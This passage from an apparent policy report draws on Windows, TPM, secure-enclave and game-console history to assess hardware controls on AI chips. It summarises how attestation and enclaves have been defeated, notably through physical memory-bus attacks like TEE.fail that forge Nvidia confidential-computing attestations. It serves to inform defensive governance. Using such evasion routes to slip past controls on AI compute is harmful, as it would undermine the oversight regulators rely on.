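| Users of the games shop Steam | October 2026 | 72.51% | 21.11% | Opt-in survey that includes Macs and Linux PCs |

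The web traffic figures come from Le Comptoir du Hardware's *Windows 11 a 5 ans* (2026) and *Een jaar na einde support Windows 10* (2026), a Dutch review of the first year after support ended. Windows Latest (2026) reports HP's estimate, and the Steam survey appears in Windows Central's *Windows 10 is losing Steam gamers*. Lansweeper scans the devices themselves, so its figures are the most direct measurement, but companies that pay for inventory software probably manage their PCs better than most. A fair summary of all four sets of figures is that between a sixth and a third of PCs still run Windows 10.

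Estimates of how many PCs cannot move to Windows 11 vary much more, mainly because they use different denominators. A 2025 analysis by the software company ControlUp, summarised in Particle.news' *Microsoft Extends Free Windows 10 Security Updates to October 2026*, found that 13% of business PCs and a quarter of consumer PCs lacked the necessary processor, TPM or Secure Boot support. Libeer (2026), in *Windows 10 Holdouts Carry Three Times the Risk of Windows 11*, gave Lansweeper's figure as 2.8% of the devices still on Windows 10. Those devices made up 16.9% of all Windows devices in Lansweeper's data, so the share of all Windows devices that could not move was about 0.5%.

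If Lansweeper is right, nearly all the Windows 10 machines left in corporate networks could run Windows 11, but their owners haven't upgraded them. In healthcare, the clearest case, Libeer reports that 23% of Windows devices still run Windows 10, but only 1.1% of those have unsuitable hardware. Esben Dochy of Lansweeper explains in Computer Weekly's *A fifth of PC devices still on Windows 10* (2026) that changing the operating system on a certified medical device can require recertification. Small firms lag because of cost. A forecast based only on hardware age would miss both groups.

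### The deadline that moved

Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10 on 14 October 2025, but it had already started selling security updates that continue past that date. Businesses could buy them for up to three years, at $61 per device for the first year, according to heise online's *Windows 10 market share rises despite end of support*. The second year costs $122, and WindowsForum's *Windows 10 ESU Year 2* (2026) notes that businesses that join in the second year pay $183 because they must also buy the first. The price doubles again to $244 in the third year, so a company that buys all three years will pay $427 per PC, which is close to the price of a cheap replacement.

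Consumers got a much better deal. Microsoft first planned to charge them $30 for one year of updates, then added free options in June 2025. According to Microsoft's *Windows 10 Consumer Extended Security Updates (ESU)*, consumers can now get updates until 12 October 2027 by syncing their PC settings, redeeming 1,000 reward points or paying $30 once. One enrolment covers up to ten devices.

Microsoft announced the second free year of Windows 10 updates on 25 June 2026, in an editor's note on an old blog post and an edit to a web page. Bissett (2026) admits in *Microsoft Moved the Windows 10 Deadline in a Footnote* that his own site, which tracks such dates, left the old one on four pages for 76 days. The last business extension runs to 10 October 2028. Support for Windows 10 therefore ends in 2025, 2027 or 2028, depending on who owns the PC and what they have signed up for. The latest of these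 dates is seven years after Windows 11 came out.

The deadline still mostly worked. In Lansweeper's data, Windows 10 fell from about half of devices in mid-2025 to the low-to-mid 40s in percentage terms when support ended, and then to 18.6% by June 2026. Much of the decline came after support ended, when businesses had to pay to delay upgrading. Libeer adds that insurers now ask whether a company runs unsupported systems, and that some policies exclude claims involving them. Lansweeper sells tools for finding such machines, so it has an interest in raising concern about them, but insurers can plausibly persuade companies that ignored Microsoft to upgrade.

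The extensions were sensible, since millions of unpatched PCs would have been easy targets for attackers. They also show how hard it is to enforce a deadline on people whose equipment still works. A regulator that wanted to switch off older AI chips would meet the same resistance from owners with far more money at stake.

### Games as a condition of use

Some game publishers have imposed a harsher penalty than missing updates by blocking players whose PCs lack a TPM. Riot Games began requiring one in 2021 for *Valorant* players on Windows 11. Electronic Arts required TPM 2.0 and Secure Boot, the PC's version of signature-checked start-up, for *Battlefield 6* in October 2025. Activision did the same a month later with *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, and checked players' PCs by remote attestation through Microsoft's cloud. Epic Games applied its *Fortnite* rule only to tournaments.

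For twenty years, ordinary owners had no immediate reason to switch on the TPM, until these publishers gave them one. Many players already had the hardware and only needed to change a firmware setting, but others couldn't comply. Before *Battlefield 6* came out, its technical director, Christian Buhl, said he wished the studio didn't need Secure Boot, because some people's PCs couldn't handle it and they wouldn't be able to play.

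It is hard to say how many people changed their settings because of a game. A count of active players who pass the check leaves out everyone who gave up. Steam's survey doesn't help much either. A Windows 10 PC can also have a TPM and Secure Boot switched on, so the share of users on Windows 11 is a poor proxy for the share with both features on. The survey is also noisy. Windows Central reports that the share of respondents using Simplified Chinese fell by 9.41 points in October 2026 alone, far more than the 1.17-point rise in Windows 11.

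CNAS cites the use of TPMs against cheating in online games as a precedent for controls on AI chips. The precedent is a good one for chips whose owners need something from a central service. An online player connects to the publisher's servers for every match, and the publisher can turn away a PC that fails the TPM check. Someone running a smuggled AI chip in a private building doesn't need to connect to anyone. Operating licences are meant to make the chip's owner depend on a central service too.

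### Repairs in the field

A control that lasts for decades will need repairs, and in 2017 the TPM needed a large one. A team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic discovered that a software library from Infineon, a German chipmaker, had been generating weak keys for about five years. The library was used in TPMs, identity cards and security tokens. An attacker could work out a private key from its public key, which owners share freely, without access to the device. The researchers estimated that recovering a common 2,048-bit private key would take up to about 140 processor-years, which an attacker could split across rented machines for roughly $20,000 to $40,000.

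Infineon wrote new firmware, and PC makers had to adapt and distribute it for their own models. But the update only fixed how TPMs generated new keys. Owners also had to find every weak key their TPM had already made and replace it, along with any certificate issued for it. BitLocker users had to suspend their encryption while they did this. Estonia, where the flaw affected around 750,000 identity cards, blocked the cards' certificates in November 2017 until holders renewed them.

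The same flaw could be harder to fix in an AI chip. If the factory had fused the weak key into the chip, no firmware update could replace it, and the manufacturer would have to either distrust genuine chips or accept statements that might be forged.

Later TPM flaws have been of several kinds:

| Class of flaw | Access an attacker needs | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage of signing keys | Software on the PC, or in some cases a network connection | Firmware update |
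| Memory errors in the standard's reference code | Privileged software on the PC | Firmware update |
| Exposed link between a separate TPM and the processor | Physical access | A start-up PIN, or a TPM inside the processor |
| Induced hardware faults in some built-in TPMs | Physical access for several hours | A strong passphrase limits the damage; new hardware removes the flaw |

The physical flaws matter most for AI chips, because the attacker may be the chip's owner. A start-up PIN protects a laptop's owner from a thief, but it doesn't stop an owner who knows the PIN.

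The other big repair was replacing Secure Boot's certificates, which had known expiry dates. Microsoft issued the certificates in 2011, and PC makers stored them in their machines' firmware. The first expired in June 2026 and the last in October. Microsoft had issued replacements in 2023 and sent them to existing PCs through Windows Update, though some machines needed new firmware from their manufacturer first. Windows 10 PCs outside the extension programme were not eligible for the replacements.

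A PC that misses the Secure Boot certificate renewal still starts and runs programs, but it loses future security fixes for the earliest stage of start-up. Windows Update has separate certificates that also expire, and TechSpot's *Windows PCs with outdated certificates will stop receiving security updates* (2026) describes the consequence of missing that renewal. In both cases Microsoft let the machine keep working and accepted weaker security, whereas an AI chip with an operating licence would stop working if the licence weren't renewed. Fifteen years' notice and a global update system were enough to make the Secure Boot renewal manageable for PCs that could tolerate a delay, which a data centre full of licensed chips could not.

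## How did secure enclaves spread, and how well did they hold?

Secure enclaves are a closer precedent than TPMs for operating licences and secure meters, because they can run protected programs on a machine whose owner may want to interfere. Apple put an enclave in every new iPhone model from 2014. Intel put one in most of its PC processors, found few uses for it there, and removed it. Nvidia has added similar protection to its data-centre GPUs, but customers can leave it off. All three have had security failures, and the ones that no update can fix mostly involve attackers with physical access to the machine.

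| Milestone | Apple's Secure Enclave | Intel SGX | Nvidia's confidential computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specified | No open standard | 2013 | Announced March 2022 |
| Shipping | September 2013 | 2015 | July 2023 for early users, early 2024 for everyone |
| In every new device | 2014, for iPhones | Never | From the H100 onwards, for the main data-centre GPUs |
| In most of the installed stock | December 2017 at the latest | No reliable count | No public count |
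| Required for use | September 2017, for the newest iOS | Only by certain programs and services | No |

### Apple's Secure Enclave

Apple's first enclave arrived in the iPhone 5s, as a small separate processor on the phone's main chip. The cheaper iPhone 5c, released at the same time, had none, but every later model has had one. Apple didn't need any other company's agreement, because it designed the chip, the phone and the operating system and delivered the updates. Unmitigated Risk attributes the enclave's success to the fact that users never had to set it up and that it protected their fingerprints and their money. From 2014, app developers could ask iOS for a fingerprint check without writing any code for the enclave.

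Apple doesn't publish a count of phones with an enclave, but iOS 11 adoption gives an upper bound on how long the rollout took. iOS 11, released in September 2017, ran only on devices with an enclave, and Apple reported that 59% of active devices were using it by early December. So most active devices had an enclave within about four years of the first shipment, and probably sooner, since some people with newer phones hadn't updated. TPM 2.0 may have taken twice as long to reach most business PCs.

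Apple's control also helped with the missing lists of correct values that had held back TPM attestation. For Private Cloud Compute, which handles AI requests on Apple's servers, the company records every production build in a public log. Customers' devices won't communicate with a server whose signed measurements don't match the log.

This is close to a best case for AI chips. Nvidia controls its GPUs and their firmware about as tightly as Apple controls a phone, but other companies make the main processors and many of the servers around them.

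### Intel SGX

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) create enclaves inside a PC's main processor. According to Unmitigated Risk, Intel designed SGX largely for copy protection, to keep a film studio's keys away from the person watching the film. That use treats the machine's owner as the adversary, as many AI chip controls would.

SGX needed far more cooperation than Apple's enclave did. PC makers had to support it in their firmware and pass on Intel's fixes. Developers had to split each program into a protected part and an ordinary part, and the protected part initially had to fit into 128 MB of memory. Intel ran the service that checked attestations. *SGX.Fail*, a set of lecture slides by Genkin and Garman, describes SGX as present on most PCs and servers with x86 processors since 2016. That is plausible for new Intel machines but can't be right for all the machines in use at the time.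 Few consumer programs ever used SGX.

The best-known program that used SGX was PowerDVD, made by the software company CyberLink. According to van Schaik, Seto and colleagues in *SoK*, it was the only software licensed to play ultra-high-definition Blu-ray discs on a PC. In 2021 Intel dropped SGX from its new consumer processors. PCs with these processors could not play the discs in PowerDVD, and CyberLink advised customers who wanted to keep watching them to stay on older hardware.

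Here the old machines had the control and the new ones lacked it, the reverse of the usual problem with legacy chips. A regulator that bases a rule on a commercial feature faces the same risk, because the manufacturer can drop the feature if it stops being profitable, harming the people who followed the rules.

SGX survived in servers, where it had paying customers. The messaging service Signal uses it to match users' contacts without seeing their address books. Intel later added Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), and AMD has an equivalent called SEV-SNP. Both protect a whole virtual machine, the software-defined computer that a cloud customer rents, so developers don't have to split their programs, which was one of the main reasons for avoiding SGX.

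### Nvidia's confidential computing

Nvidia announced confidential computing along with the H100 in March 2022 and began shipping the chips that autumn, but customers couldn't yet use the feature. An early-access version followed in July 2023 (Nertney 2023, *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100*). *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur 2025) dates the general release to February 2024, while *NVIDIA H100 Confidential Computing* (McDowell 2024) dates it to late April. Either way, the hardware was on sale for more than a year before the feature was generally available. A control that needs both new chips and new firmware could easily have a similar delay.

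Nvidia can't provide this protection alone. The server's main processor must support Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV, and the cloud provider must configure the machine. The customer should then check signed statements from both the main processor and the GPU. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the GPU releases the keys for a protected session only after these checks succeed. Most existing AI programs should run without changes, so Nvidia avoided the burden that SGX placed on developers.

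But confidential computing is still off in an H100's ordinary operating mode. Industry figures suggest that many organisations are only trying the technology. VentureBeat reports a survey by the research firm IDC and the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group, in which 75% of organisations were "adopting" confidential computing, with 18% using it in production and 57% running pilots. Checking attestations was the top difficulty, named by 84%. The survey covered confidential computing in general, so it doesn't show how many GPUs use it.

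On Nvidia's B300 servers, a customer can verify that the GPUs are in confidential mode, but *The Serialized Bridge* (2026) found that the customer can't yet get signed evidence about the software and routing tables that determine which GPUs can communicate. The paper treats this as a gap in customers' protection. It also matters for the proposed AI controls, because a regulator trying to limit cluster size would need much the same evidence.

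In full confidential mode, Nvidia disables the H100's performance counters because they could reveal what a customer is doing. Ansari regards these counters as the cheapest starting point for measuring compute, but a regulator can't simply ask customers to use them and confidential mode together. Nvidia could perhaps let its own firmware read the counters and release only a signed total, which would reveal much less, but it would have to build that feature.

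### The attack record

The table gives the main published findings. "Software" means the attacker only needs to run code on the machine, sometimes with full control of its operating system. "Hands on" means the attacker needs physical access to the machine.

| Year | Finding | Product | Access needed | Published cost | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Foreshadow | Intel SGX | Software | None given | Update and new attestation keys |
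| 2019 | Boot ROM flaw | iPhones up to the iPhone X | Hands on | Free software | Replacement |
| 2019 | Plundervolt | Intel SGX | Software, with full control | None given | Update |
| 2022 | ÆPIC Leak | Intel SGX | Software, with full control | Price of an affected PC | Update |
| 2025 | Battering RAM | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Hands on | About $50 | Nothing for existing machines |
| 2025 | WireTap | Intel SGX on servers | Hands on | Under $1,000 | Nothing for existing machines |
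| 2025 | TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and GPU attestation that relies on them | Hands on, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Nothing for existing machines |
| 2026 | DDRop | Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | Hands on | "Low", no figure | Probably replacement |

Software attacks on SGX were frequent and serious, but Intel could usually fix the flaws they exploited. Physical attacks are harder to fix. Researchers cited by SecurityWeek confirmed that neither software nor firmware updates could fix one such attack, Battering RAM.

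The iPhone flaw shows the value of a separate enclave. It was in the boot ROM of the phone's main processor, so Apple couldn't repair the hundreds of millions of phones it had already sold. The models released in 2018 were already immune. The flaw also didn't by itself open the Secure Enclave, so a stranger who picked up a locked phone still needed the passcode to read most of its data. But in 2020 the Chinese research team Pangu reported another unfixable flaw, in the enclave itself, on some of the same phones.

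Roots of trust that once looked safe can also fail years later. In March 2026 the researcher Mark Ermolov extracted a root SGX key from Gemini Lake, a family of low-end Intel chips that first shipped in 2017. The key is fused into the hardware, so Intel can't change it.

### How slowly the fixes arrived

An update fixes a flaw only once people install it. The best evidence on how long this takes comes from van Schaik and colleagues, who studied six SGX flaws published between 2018 and 2020. They downloaded every firmware update they could find from six large manufacturers: ASRock, Dell, Gigabyte, HP, Lenovo and MSI. The updates contained about 173,000 pieces of Intel and AMD processor code, of which around 5,300 were the first fix for one of the six flaws on a particular product. They then counted the days between the flaw's publication and the arrival of each fix.

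The typical manufacturer took 52 days to publish fixes for half of its products. HP was fastest, at 25 days, and Lenovo slowest, at 125. Some products had a fix before the flaw became public, while others did not get one for many months.

The real delays were longer, because the researchers left out products that never received a fix, as they couldn't tell whether one existed. They also measured when a fix became available rather than when owners installed it. PC firmware usually has to be installed manually, and a failed installation can damage the machine, so many owners probably never installed the fixes.

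Fixes for ordinary software arrive much sooner. An earlier study cited by van Schaik and colleagues found that 78.8% of software flaws had a fix by the day they became public. Microsoft distributed Intel's processor fixes through Windows within a week for three of the six SGX flaws, and within 83 days for all of them. But those fixes loaded too late in the start-up process to restore a PC's trusted status. Because SGX is designed to protect against a hostile operating system, it couldn't rely on the operating system to keep it secure, which made it slow to repair.

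Intel has since built a way for operating systems to deliver the full repair on newer servers. But Intel's *Platform Security Guidance* still requires all relevant parties to deploy the updates before anyone can rely on the attestations.

Slow updates forced companies that relied on SGX to either reject every machine that lacked the latest fix and lose honest customers, or accept outdated machines and let attackers in. CyberLink accepted outdated machines, and researchers were able to extract the attestation keys from a PC that was still vulnerable to Foreshadow and use them to obtain the keys that unlock Blu-ray discs.

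The other case, which involved more money, was Secret Network, a blockchain (a shared transaction ledger) that used SGX to keep transactions private. Its tokens were worth about $150 million in October 2022. Every participating machine's enclave held the same master key. Researchers privately told Intel about the ÆPIC Leak vulnerability in December 2021 and published it on 9 August 2022. Two months later, Intel's attestation service still rated vulnerable machines as trusted. Van Schaik and colleagues registered an ordinary server with the network and extracted the master key.

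Intel had planned to stop trusting unpatched machines by March 2023, seven months after publication. After hearing from the researchers, it moved the date up to 29 November 2022 for some of those machines. Secret Network stopped accepting new machines earlier, on 4 October. But *How Stuff Gets eXposed*, on the researchers' website SGX.Fail, warns that nobody can guarantee the privacy of transactions made before then. A regulator would face a similar problem with old usage reports, because a leaked signing key would make it hard to know which were genuine.

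AI chips should be easier to patch than home PCs because there are far fewer chip models, professionals run them, and Nvidia signs the firmware itself. But an owner who wants to evade a control has no reason to install an update that would stop them from doing so. The verifier would therefore have to reject outdated chips after a deadline, and a short deadline could stop honest data centres too.

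### When the attacker owns the machine

Between 30 September and 28 October 2025, two research groups published three cheap physical attacks on server enclaves. One group published Battering RAM. The other, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, published WireTap and then extended it into TEE.fail. TEE.fail was the most important of the three because it worked against the newest Intel and AMD servers. The Hacker News puts the equipment cost at under $1,000. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) calls it a three-minute attack, whereas *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* puts the time at about 15 minutes.

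The researchers extracted secret attestation keys even from some fully updated machines. According to The Hacker News (2025), they could then run AI work without protection while Nvidia's attestation scheme accepted it as protected. The GPU scheme relies on the server's main processor, so they could do this with that processor's keys and didn't need to extract one from the GPU.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that physical attacks like this one remain outside what the company's products are meant to resist. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix.

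The vendors reply that they built enclaves for cloud customers, who mainly worry about other tenants, network intruders, and the provider's software and remote staff. Guards and locked doors stop most physical threats, and Intel urges customers to protect their machines physically. This is a reasonable way to sell a cloud product, but it is awkward because the provider that the enclave is supposed to keep out also controls physical access to the machines.

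Stronger protection would also be harder to extend to large memories. The first version of SGX kept data in memory secret and checked that they were up to date, but it protected only a small amount of memory. To cover the large memories of cloud servers, Intel and AMD settled for designs without that check. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a small, cheap device that exploits the missing check. It takes minutes to install and can forge attestations on Intel TDX. Earlier devices slowed the server down, which an alert verifier might have noticed, but this one doesn't.

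Companies choose to leave physical attacks out of scope, and they sometimes make exceptions. In December 2025 AMD released firmware to fix a flaw that required physical access, although AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes the attack as outside what AMD promises to protect against. Companies may therefore fix other out-of-scope flaws if firmware can correct them. A regulator would want a contract that requires such fixes, because customers currently have no guarantee of them.

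Nvidia promises a little more than Intel and AMD do. It lists "basic physical attacks" among the threats it covers and excludes only "sophisticated" ones. It also aims to ensure that someone who taps a server's data or memory connections learns nothing. But the main processor protects the server's memory, and Intel and AMD exclude this kind of attack, so Nvidia's promise on that point can be no stronger than theirs.

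All this is a moderate risk for a cloud customer, but it removes the assumption the whole scheme rests on when a regulator is checking the owner of an AI chip. The owner has the machine, controls the building, and can practise on spare hardware. At 15 minutes per server, 1,000 servers would take about 250 hours of work. That would do little to deter a company that had spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the servers.

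The closest existing test comes from blockchain networks that let strangers contribute machines and use attestation to decide whom to trust. TEE.fail describes an attestation with nonsensical contents that still passed at Intel's highest trust level. The researchers demonstrated the attack on test versions of two such systems, so no real users lost anything. But the result weakens the case for letting regulators judge a remote machine by its signature alone.

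Findings from 2026 show more ways to mislead a verifier without touching the hardware. Tom's Hardware describes an attack in which a malicious cloud host can read protected memory on AMD machines and forge their attestation reports. AMD can't dismiss this attack as out of scope, because its design treats the firmware involved as untrusted. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports work led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on a protocol for connecting to enclaves. A user can verify a genuine machine and still send data to a compromised one. Sardar's team tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this. The affected systems included WhatsApp's private AI processing service.

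Sardar's result means that, for AI chips, a valid signature shows that a genuine chip answered, but not that the same chip is doing the work in question. Nvidia's system is also proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect, according to *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study of it.

Some parts of Nvidia's design would still suit a regulator better than SGX did. The original SGX attestation proved only that some genuine Intel processor had signed a statement, and deliberately hid which one. This protected users' privacy but made it hard to trace a leaked key to a machine. Each H100 has its own identity key, and if someone notices that the key has leaked, Nvidia can revoke that chip's certificate. The GPU's memory also sits in the same package as the processor, so it is harder to reach than a server's removable memory.

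A control that ran entirely inside the GPU package would avoid the weakness that TEE.fail exploited. It would still have to protect the GPU's own key from an owner with laboratory equipment, and the attacks on server processors give little indication of how long that key would stay secret.

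## How long did game consoles resist their owners?

Ten major consoles launched since 2001 lasted a median of about 20 months before owners could run software the maker hadn't approved. The original Xbox lasted six months, and the Xbox One more than ten years.

Consoles are the closest precedent for defending a device against its owner. The maker controls the chip's design and the firmware, signs every game and runs the online service. The owner can keep the machine at home for years and take it apart. 3mdeb's *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019), an attendee's account of a talk by Microsoft engineer Tony Chen, describes the Xbox's owner as the threat.

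Console makers have a stronger financial incentive to protect their controls than AI chipmakers do. They often sell the hardware below cost and earn the money back on games, so piracy threatens their whole business. An AI chipmaker has already been paid by the time a buyer tries to get around a control. It may care about smuggling for legal and political reasons, but a government shouldn't assume it will defend a location check as hard as Sony defends game sales.

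### The record

Early consoles checked the cartridge or disc but not the code on it. Sony's first PlayStation, from 1994, worked this way, and dozens of designs for "modchips", small circuits that owners add to a console, appeared within a year (Prado, *Breaking the console*). The original Xbox was one of the first major consoles with a chain of signature checks like the one in modern AI chips, so the table starts with it.

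A console counts as broken from the month when owners other than the discoverer could first run unapproved code on it. Private demonstrations don't count, and neither do tricks that only play copied discs. A "software" break is one that doesn't require tools or opening the case.

| Console | Launch | First break | Months | Access needed | Did an update repair sold units? | Revised hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
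| Original Xbox | Nov 2001 | May 2002 | 6 | Open case | No | Late 2002 |
| Xbox 360 | Nov 2005 | Feb 2007 | 15 | Open case | Yes | Only for a later flaw, after 2011 |
| PlayStation 3 | Nov 2006 | Aug 2010 | 45 | USB port | Yes, but Sony's signing key leaked soon after | 2011 |
| Wii | Nov 2006 | Feb 2008 | 15 | Memory card | Yes, after several attempts | Only for a deeper flaw, about 2008 |
| PlayStation 4 | Nov 2013 | First half of 2016 | About 28 | Software | Yes | Not needed |
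| Xbox One | Nov 2013 | July 2024 | 128 | Software | Yes | Not needed |
| Switch | Mar 2017 | Apr 2018 | 14 | USB port | No | Mid-2018 |
| Xbox Series X and S | Nov 2020 | July 2024 | 44 | Software | Yes | Not needed |
| PlayStation 5 | Nov 2020 | Oct 2022 | 23 | Software | Yes | Not needed |
| Switch 2 | June 2025 | Oct 2026 | 17 | Software | Yes, within three weeks | Not needed |

Some of these dates are open to argument. A few Switch owners with old software had a more limited method about two months earlier, and George Hotz, an American hacker, published a partial break of the PlayStation 3 in January 2010. Neither would change the median, which depends only on the two middle values:

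6, 14, 15, 15, **17, 23**, 28, 44, 45, 128

median = (17 + 23) ÷ 2 = 20 months

A stricter definition of a break would leave one console, the Xbox Series, unbroken. The 2024 break of the Xbox One and Xbox Series reached the system that runs apps and menus, but not the code that starts the machine. Someone has since broken that code on the Xbox One, but Prado lists no such break for the Series, which is now six years old. Leaving the Series out would make consoles look weaker than they are, so it should count as having lasted at least until today. It has already outlasted the 20-month median, so the median would not change.

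Ten consoles are too few to support much more than that. If they were independent draws from one population, we could be about 98% confident that the true median lies between 14 and 45 months, the second-shortest and second-longest times. But they aren't independent, because three companies made all ten, each company learned from its earlier failures, and some of the same people attacked several of the consoles. Twenty months is a reasonable first guess for the next console, but it is a poor forecast for any particular AI chip.

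The older times may also be too long as a guide to the present, because attackers can now use AI tools. Sammy Hajhamid, a security researcher, broke the Switch 2 with help from OpenAI's coding agent Codex, according to *Switch 2 Supposedly Jailbroken Via Software-Only Exploit* (Doolan, 2026). *In the Age of Jailbroken Consoles* (Barr, 2026) describes people with little expertise using AI tools to get around console restrictions. But the Switch 2 lasted three months longer than the original Switch, so its date alone doesn't show that consoles are now broken sooner.

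### How far a break spreads

We can't infer from the date of a break how many machines it opened. Some breaks need a laboratory, or at least the skills of someone who works in one. In 2002 Andrew Huang, then at MIT, recovered the original Xbox's hidden start-up code using custom equipment connected to the circuit board. Very few owners could have repeated his work, but they didn't need to, because knowing the code helped others write replacements for it.

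A hobbyist could repeat the 2011 break of the Xbox 360 with cheap parts, but had to open the console and work on its circuit board. No software update could fix the flaw, and Microsoft dealt with it only in later models. The time needed to modify each console limited how widely the break spread.

The Wii break of 2008 needed only a file on a memory card, so anyone who could follow instructions could use it. The PlayStation 5 has had a similar problem. TechSpot's *A new PS5 jailbreak works on almost every firmware version* (2026) reported in September on a break that covered nearly all of the console's software versions. Once someone publishes a break like this, opening one more machine takes almost no extra effort or money.

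A laboratory finding can also become something anyone can download. In December 2010 a group called fail0verflow showed that an error in how Sony signed PlayStation 3 software let outsiders work out the private key. Hotz then published the key, so anyone could sign software that the consoles would accept as Sony's own. Sony sued him and later settled, but the consoles' root of trust depended on the key, and Sony could not easily revoke it.

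For AI chips, the important question is therefore how many chips one break unlocks. An attacker who learns a secret that belongs to one chip has to start again on the next, but one who learns the manufacturer's signing key, or finds a flaw that works through software, may get every chip of that model at once. A company with 10,000 smuggled chips could afford a fairly expensive break if it worked on all of them.

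### The Switch's boot ROM

The Nintendo Switch is an especially relevant case because Nvidia made its processor. In April 2018 Kate Temkin and the hacking group ReSwitched disclosed a flaw in the processor's boot ROM. An owner could exploit the flaw with physical access and inexpensive equipment, without opening the console. Silicon Republic's *Researcher finds ‘unpatchable’ vulnerability in Nintendo Switch consoles* (2018) reported that the flaw affected every Switch then available. It also affected other products with the same chip, including some Chromebooks.

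Nintendo could fix only newly manufactured consoles, not those it had already sold, according to MITRE's *TID-220*, an entry in a catalogue of threats to embedded devices. Engadget's *Hackers find an 'unpatchable' way to breach the Nintendo Switch* (2018) put the number already shipped at 14.8 million, but that was roughly Nintendo's total for the end of 2017. By the end of March 2018, Nintendo had sold about 17.8 million.

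Revised consoles reached shops around July, as TechRadar's *Nintendo Switch hardware patch reportedly found in brand new units* and HotHardware's *Nintendo Switch With BootROM Patch Hits Retail* reported. Nintendo had already sold nearly 20 million Switches by then. A newer version of the chip followed in 2019. In 2020 a commercial group began selling a modchip for the revised models, but buyers had to open the console and solder it in.

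By 2025 Nintendo had sold more than 150 million Switches, of which only about one in eight were permanently open. That average can mislead, because people who wanted an open console could check serial numbers and buy an early one second-hand. If one production run of AI chips had a boot ROM flaw, smugglers could likewise seek out chips from that run.

Owners had to repeat the Switch jailbreak every time they started the console, and nobody could use it remotely, according to Daring Fireball's *Nvidia Tegra Flaw Allows Nintendo Switch to Be Jailbroken* (2018). This made it much less alarming for ordinary users than a flaw that let strangers in over the internet. These limits would reassure a regulator less, since the owner of a smuggled chip is present at every start and has good reason to repeat the process.

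The Switch case shows that a single mistake can affect many devices when one company supplies the chip. It isn't evidence that the H100 has a similar flaw, because the Switch used a mobile chip from 2015 and Nvidia has had years to improve its designs.

### The Xbox One

Microsoft designed the Xbox One on the assumption that its owner would attack every part of it. *Guarding Against Physical Attacks* (Chen, 2019), a talk abstract, explains that the console could not trust data from its flash memory, hard drive or even main memory. It trusted only the main processor, because altering a chip with such tiny features would cost too much.

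According to 3mdeb, Microsoft wanted an attack to cost more than ten games, or about $600. The designers did not try to stop attackers who would spend thousands of dollars on the equipment chip companies use for analysis and debugging. This limit was sensible for a console, since few people would spend more on piracy than they could save.

A separate security processor in the Xbox One checked each stage of start-up and refused old versions of the software. Each key was available only during the stage that needed it. Updates replaced whole system files instead of editing them, so switching the console off and on returned it to a known state. Microsoft also expected some layers to fail. According to the abstract for *Hacking the Xbox One*, a 2026 RE//verse conference talk, the console protected each layer separately and tied it to keys that changed between versions, so someone who broke one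 version could not automatically read or run the next.

Only the boot ROM lay outside this arrangement. The security researcher Markus Gaasedelen presented a break of it on the original 2013 model in that talk in March 2026. TechSpot (2026) called it the first public, reproducible breach of the console's hardware defences and reported that it gave full control of the system. The attack requires physical access, and Schneier notes in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* that no update can repair the flaw. According to Pure Xbox's *The Day Has Finally Arrived* (2026), the break took more than 12 years. The table's shorter figure of 128 months is for the 2024 software break, which Microsoft repaired.

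Microsoft kept improving the hardware during those years. A slide in Weston (2018), *Hardening with Hardware*, lists protection against physical attack as a feature of the Xbox One X, a more powerful model from 2017. That one line does not establish that the protection would stop Gaasedelen's method, but Prado describes the method as breaking only the original Xbox One.

Some of the praise for the console is overstated. Chen wrote in 2019 that neither the Xbox One nor the PlayStation 4 had been cracked for piracy or cheating in almost six years. He was wrong about the PlayStation 4, because some owners whose consoles ran old software had been playing pirated games since early 2018. 3mdeb also recalls Chen describing a group that bought several Xboxes and defeated some of their protections with sophisticated methods. If that is accurate, the group had made progress against the hardware long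 before 2026, without giving owners anything they could use.

### Better design or weaker motive?

The Xbox One resisted its owners for so long in good part because of its design. *A Security Architect's View of Printed Circuit Board Attacks* (Harrison, Jessurun and Tehranipoor, 2024) traces console modchips to mistakes in security architecture and implementation. Microsoft removed many of the mistakes that had compromised its earlier consoles. When it left a flaw in ordinary software, as in 2024, the console's separate layers contained the damage.

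But people also had less reason to attack the Xbox One. Commenters on Hacker News, a technology forum, point out that pirates and cheats could use a PC instead, since many of the same games were available there. Microsoft also offered an official developer mode, so hobbyists could run their own programs, including emulators for older consoles, without breaking the console's security. The console also sold fairly poorly, as OpenCritic's *The Xbox One, Once Dubbed Microsoft’s “Most Secure Product Ever”* (2026) notes, so fewer people would have been able to use a break.

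The PlayStation 3 also fits the motive explanation. Sony let owners install Linux, a free operating system, for the console's first few years. It dropped the option from new models in September 2009 and removed it from existing ones in April 2010. The first break that ordinary owners could use went on sale that August. Hotz's partial break came before the April update and was part of Sony's reason for it, but by then people buying new models already couldn't install Linux.

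Poor sales alone don't protect a console. The original Xbox sold about 24 million, far fewer than the PlayStation 2, but its security lasted only six months. Its design had mistakes that people could find quickly.

The PlayStation 5 and Xbox Series come closest to a fair comparison, because they were released two days apart in November 2020. The PlayStation lasted 23 months and the Xbox 44. Sony has shipped more than 100 million PlayStation 5s, while Microsoft has sold an estimated 38 million Xbox Series consoles (Gilbert, 2026, *Xbox Series X|S Estimated At 38M Sales*). This gap supports the motive explanation. But the Xbox Series also built on the Xbox One's security design and kept its developer mode, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of motive from that of design.

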